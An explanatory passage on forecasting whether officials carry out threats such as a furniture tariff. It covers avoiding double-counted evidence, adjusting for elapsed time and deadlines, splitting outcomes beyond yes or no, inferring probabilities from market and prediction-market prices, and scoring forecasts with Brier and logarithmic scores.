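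Researchers who study political statements face the same problem. In *Jawboning the Fed*, Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026) collected 11,696 Reuters articles that might contain political pressure on the US Federal Reserve. Before looking for such pressure, they grouped the articles into 7,707 events so that heavy coverage of one remark would not be counted as many remarks. An earlier draft, *Political pressure and markets reaction*, describes a case in which interest-rate expectations fell clearly after a president's statement but moved less when the Treasury secretary echoed it the next day.

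Different kinds of evidence can overlap too. Suppose customs issues a bulletin to importers after 90% of the orders that take effect on time and 30% of those that don't, and never issues one without an order. After a signed order, the bulletin is three times as likely if the tariff is coming, so it raises the forecast from 73% to 89%. But if the company compared all threats, with and without orders, it would find a bulletin in 72% of those carried out and 3% of the rest, a ratio of 24. Applying that ratio to the 73% forecast would count the order twice and give 98%. The company should ask how much the bulletin adds once it knows about the order.

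### Deadlines and elapsed time

The company also sees a 30% chance that, within the same 90 days, the president will impose some other tariff on the partner without naming a date first. If this is equally likely to happen on each day that it hasn't yet happened, the chance for the days that remain is

1 − (1 − P)^(r/T)

where P is the original probability, T is the full period and r is the number of days left. With 30 days left, this gives 1 − 0.7^(1/3), or about 11%. Sixty quiet days have used up most of the time in which the tariff could have come, so a forecaster who still says 30% has forgotten to update.

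The furniture tariff is different because the president named a date. Hardly anyone expected it before 30 May, so 60 days without it don't make it less likely. The formula would wrongly cut the forecast from 25% to 9% by 30 April. Only other evidence, such as the missing order, should lower the forecast over that period.

The chance of a tariff also drops suddenly if the stated date passes without one. By 31 May the tariff can no longer start on time, so the company has to estimate the chance that it will start late. Governments miss deadlines often enough for this to matter. The Canadian tariffs of August 2026, for example, started three days after the date in the original notice.

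Prediction markets show that an event can be likely to happen eventually but unlikely to happen by a particular date. Their contracts pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents roughly means a 20% chance. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studies Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, which often lists the same question with several deadlines. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States attacked Iran, traders put the chance of a strike at 20% by 28 February, 63% by 31 March and 75% by 31 December. Someone who saw only the first price might have concluded that traders thought an attack was unlikely.

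Traders saw a 43% chance that the first strike would come in March and an 80% chance that there would be no strike before March. The three prices therefore also implied a 54% chance (43/80) of a strike in March if none had happened by then.

Traders were much better at judging whether such events would happen than when. Fan and colleagues compared Polymarket prices on conflicts with a forecast that kept the traders' overall probability but assumed a constant daily risk. The prices reduced the timing error by only 9%, and the margin of error included no improvement. The constant-risk formula is therefore a reasonable starting point when nobody has set a date.

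A trader can lose money on an event that becomes likely only after the market's deadline. *Forecasting Binary Economic Events in Modern Mercantilism* lists a 2025 market that put the chance of a court forcing Trump to refund tariffs by the end of that year at 13%. The Supreme Court opened the way to refunds in February 2026, when bets on a refund order by the deadline had already lost.

### Outcomes between yes and no

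The company's 25% estimate covers only the full tariff starting on time. To plan for the summer, the company divides the remaining 75% among other outcomes.

| Outcome by 28 August | On 1 March | After a signed order |
|---|---|---|
| The 30% tariff starts on 30 May | 25% | 73% |
| The 30% tariff starts later | 10% | 8% |
| A lower tariff, or one on fewer kinds of furniture | 15% | 9% |
| A different trade measure, such as a quota | 10% | 2% |
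| No new measure, because the partner gives in | 15% | 6% |
| No new measure, though the partner does not give in | 25% | 2% |

As of 1 March, there is a 25% chance that the threatened tariff will take effect on time, but a 60% chance of some new trade barrier by the end of August. A manager who hears only the 25% figure might reasonably do nothing, but might order some of the furniture early after seeing the whole table. The signed order nearly triples the chance that the tariff will take effect on time, but raises the chance of some new barrier only from 60% to 92%.

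The table can also be used to update the forecast after a missed deadline. If there is no tariff by 31 May, the chance of a late one rises from 10% to 13% (10 out of the remaining 75).

Forecasters easily overlook substitution, in which a government drops one measure and gets much the same result with another. Trump did this after the Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs. According to *Trump's New Tariffs* (Froman 2026), the new and planned duties were close to the original ones by July 2026. An importer who had correctly forecast the ruling but hadn't considered substitution would have been unprepared for the replacement duties.

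### Checking the forecast against markets

Market prices are a useful check on a forecast because traders who are wrong lose money. But few markets directly price the chance that a government will carry out a threat, so a forecaster usually has to infer it from a change in some other price.

In *Threats to central bank independence*, Bianchi, Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2023) estimated how Trump's tweets criticising the Federal Reserve changed the chance of a rate cut implied by market prices. They used futures contracts whose value depends on the average interest rate in a later month, and measured how prices changed within minutes of each tweet. On average, the expected rate fell by 0.26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The Fed usually changes its rate by 25 basis points at a time, so Bianchi and colleagues interpret this as a rise of about 1 percentage point in the chance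 of a cut.

Over a day the average fall was 2.15 basis points, which implies a rise of 8.6 percentage points in that chance. The longer period gives traders time to think, but other news also arrives during it, so it is harder to be sure the tweet caused the change.

Baretti and colleagues found a similar effect over a much longer period, from 1988 to 2025. Each time a politician publicly pressed the Fed for lower rates, the expected rate fell by about 1 basis point, equivalent to a 4-percentage-point increase in the chance of a cut. Pressure for higher rates had no detectable effect. The response was stronger when the Fed's board was aligned with the administration, which makes sense if traders consider whether decision-makers are likely to cooperate.

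A president's words can move expectations a little without reversing them. On 7 October 2026 Trump said interest rates should come down, while traders on Kalshi, another prediction market, put the chance of a rise that year at 80%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Trump wants rate cuts* (2026).

For a share price, the basic calculation is

price change = change in probability × effect if the event happens

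Suppose the furniture tariff would cut a retailer's shares by 10%, and they fall by 1% after the president's post. This implies that traders have raised their estimate of the tariff's probability by 10 percentage points. The estimate may have gone from 2% to 12%, or from 60% to 70%, and we can't tell which from the fall alone. If the tariff would cut the shares by only 5%, the same fall implies a rise of 20 percentage points. A small change in price can therefore mean that traders don't believe the threat, that they already expected the tariff, or that they think it would do little harm.

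On 16 July 2025, reports suggested that Trump was about to fire Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair. Fortune (2025) reported that the S&P 500 fell 0.6% before Trump denied it about an hour later, and that traders put the chance of a rate cut by September as high as 80%, up from 57% the day before. Neither figure measures the chance that Powell would be fired. If, hypothetically, investors expected his firing to cut share prices by 6%, the 0.6% fall would imply that they thought it had become only 10 percentage points more likely.

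### Reading a prediction-market price

A prediction market may offer a contract on the threat itself, which avoids this conversion. Suppose traders price the furniture tariff at 35 cents while the company's forecast is 25%. The company should check the contract's terms before changing its forecast. If the contract pays out for a 30% tariff that starts at any time up to 28 August, the company's own probability for that outcome is 25% plus 10%, or 35%, which matches the market.

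Prices can also be biased. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 and found that political prices were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the outcome had about an 83% chance of paying out, and by the same adjustment, one at 30 cents would have about a 17% chance. But Le's political category includes elections as well as government policy, so the company should be wary of applying the correction to a tariff.

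Forecasts based on statements of intent may have a different bias. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and that this bias appeared only after people began trading. The goals were those of private individuals, and a president has more power and faces more obstacles, so the result is only a reason to check for the same bias in markets on official promises.

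Some prediction markets are too small for their prices to be good evidence. *Forecasting Binary Economic Events in Modern Mercantilism* (2025) lists an 83% price on Trump lowering tariffs on Mexico by the end of 2025. People had traded only $6,965 on the question, so one person with a few thousand dollars could have moved the price a lot.

Large markets can differ slightly as well. In the weeks before the 2024 presidential election, Polymarket's price for a Trump victory averaged 2.4 points higher than Kalshi's, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). One trader reportedly built a position of more than $30 million on Trump at the time, although the paper doesn't estimate how much of the gap this explains. A gap that small isn't a good reason to change a tariff forecast.

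### How accurate forecasts have been

There seems to be no published record of how well forecasters, markets or AI systems predict whether officials will carry out their threats. The closest evidence comes from broader questions about politics and conflict.

In March 2025 Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before the outcome, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. Fan and colleagues point out that 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets have resolved No, so someone who always said No would have been right about three times in four. They therefore looked only at events that did happen, using 208 unscheduled events in conflicts, such as strikes, ceasefires and talks.

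A day before the first report of each event, the most heavily traded contract was priced at 50 cents or more in only 56% of the cases where it was already trading. A week before, the figure was 43%. For 51 scheduled central bank decisions, it was 100% a day before and 98% a week before. This supports giving extra weight to a threat with a formal timetable, though a central bank that has to announce a decision on a known date is much easier to predict than a president who can ignore his own deadline.

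Accuracy also varied by type of event. The median price a day before the event was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, 76 cents for sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 32 cents for military strikes. Sanctions are probably the best comparison for tariffs, since a government usually has to prepare legal documents for both, but that group had only 18 events.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) tested AI models on questions from the first half of 2025, including whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without any news, a model correctly predicted No with 85% confidence. Given headlines that such a rise was likely, it switched to Yes with 65% confidence. It treated talk of a tariff as evidence that officials had nearly finished imposing one, a mistake human forecasters also make.

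In the same study, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each answered 21 of 25 geopolitical questions correctly without news. Newer models forecast much better, so these figures are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The study's Brier scores may also be unreliable. GPT-4.1 got 22 of the 25 right but had a Brier score of 0.40, when the worst possible score with that many correct answers is 0.34. This is probably because the scoring sometimes treated a model's confidence in No as its probability of Yes. Readers can make the same error when a forecaster writes "80% confident" without naming the event.

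An AI system's forecasts can be compared with the market price, a baseline that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls "very hard to beat". *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) recommends comparing forecasts with the price at the same moment, because an event that is uncertain a week ahead may be almost settled a few hours before.

### What "always bet on no" earns

Suppose 25 of 100 tariff threats lead to a tariff on time. Someone who gives every threat a 0% chance is right 75% of the time but has an average Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that saying 50% every time also scores 0.25.

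| Forecasting method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.25 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Always 25% | 0.19 |
| 73% with a signed order, 7% without one | 0.10 |

Always saying No looks much better when events are rarer. If only 5 of 100 threats are carried out, a forecaster who always says No is right 95% of the time and gets a Brier score of 0.05 without reading any of the threats.

In a real example, Fan and colleagues used Polymarket prices to estimate each day whether various events would happen within a week. Only 3.9% of the estimates were followed by the event in that time, so always estimating 0% would have scored 0.039. The price of the contract with the first deadline at least a week away had a worse score, 0.062, partly because the contract also covered events after the week ended. But a reader who treated a price of at least 50 cents as a warning would have caught 43.5% of the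 events, while always estimating 0% would have caught none. About three in four of the warnings would have been false alarms.

Combining the prices for all the deadlines gave a better Brier score of 0.033. With this method, 44.5% of the warnings were right, but they covered only 18.8% of the events. Which method is preferable depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed attack, which the Brier score doesn't take into account.

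In an invented example, a company faces 100 threats, of which 5 are real. Each real one costs it 100 units if it is unprepared and 40 if it is prepared, and preparing costs 5 each time. A forecaster who always says 0% has a Brier score of 0.05, and the company loses 500 units. Another forecaster gives a 30% chance to 20 of the threats, including all 5 real ones, and 0% to the rest. This forecaster's score is 0.038, only slightly better, but the company prepares for those 20 threats and loses 300 units in total.

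Averaging over easy and hard questions can hide skill at predicting rare events even more. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses scores about 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but does somewhat better on the coin tosses scores about 0.10 and appears more skilled, since lower scores are better.

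The paper therefore recommends reporting the logarithmic score and calibration as well. Calibration means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gave a 0% chance to a tariff that later took effect receives an infinite penalty. A forecast of 1% avoids that, but the penalty is still about 13 times as large as for a forecast of 70%.
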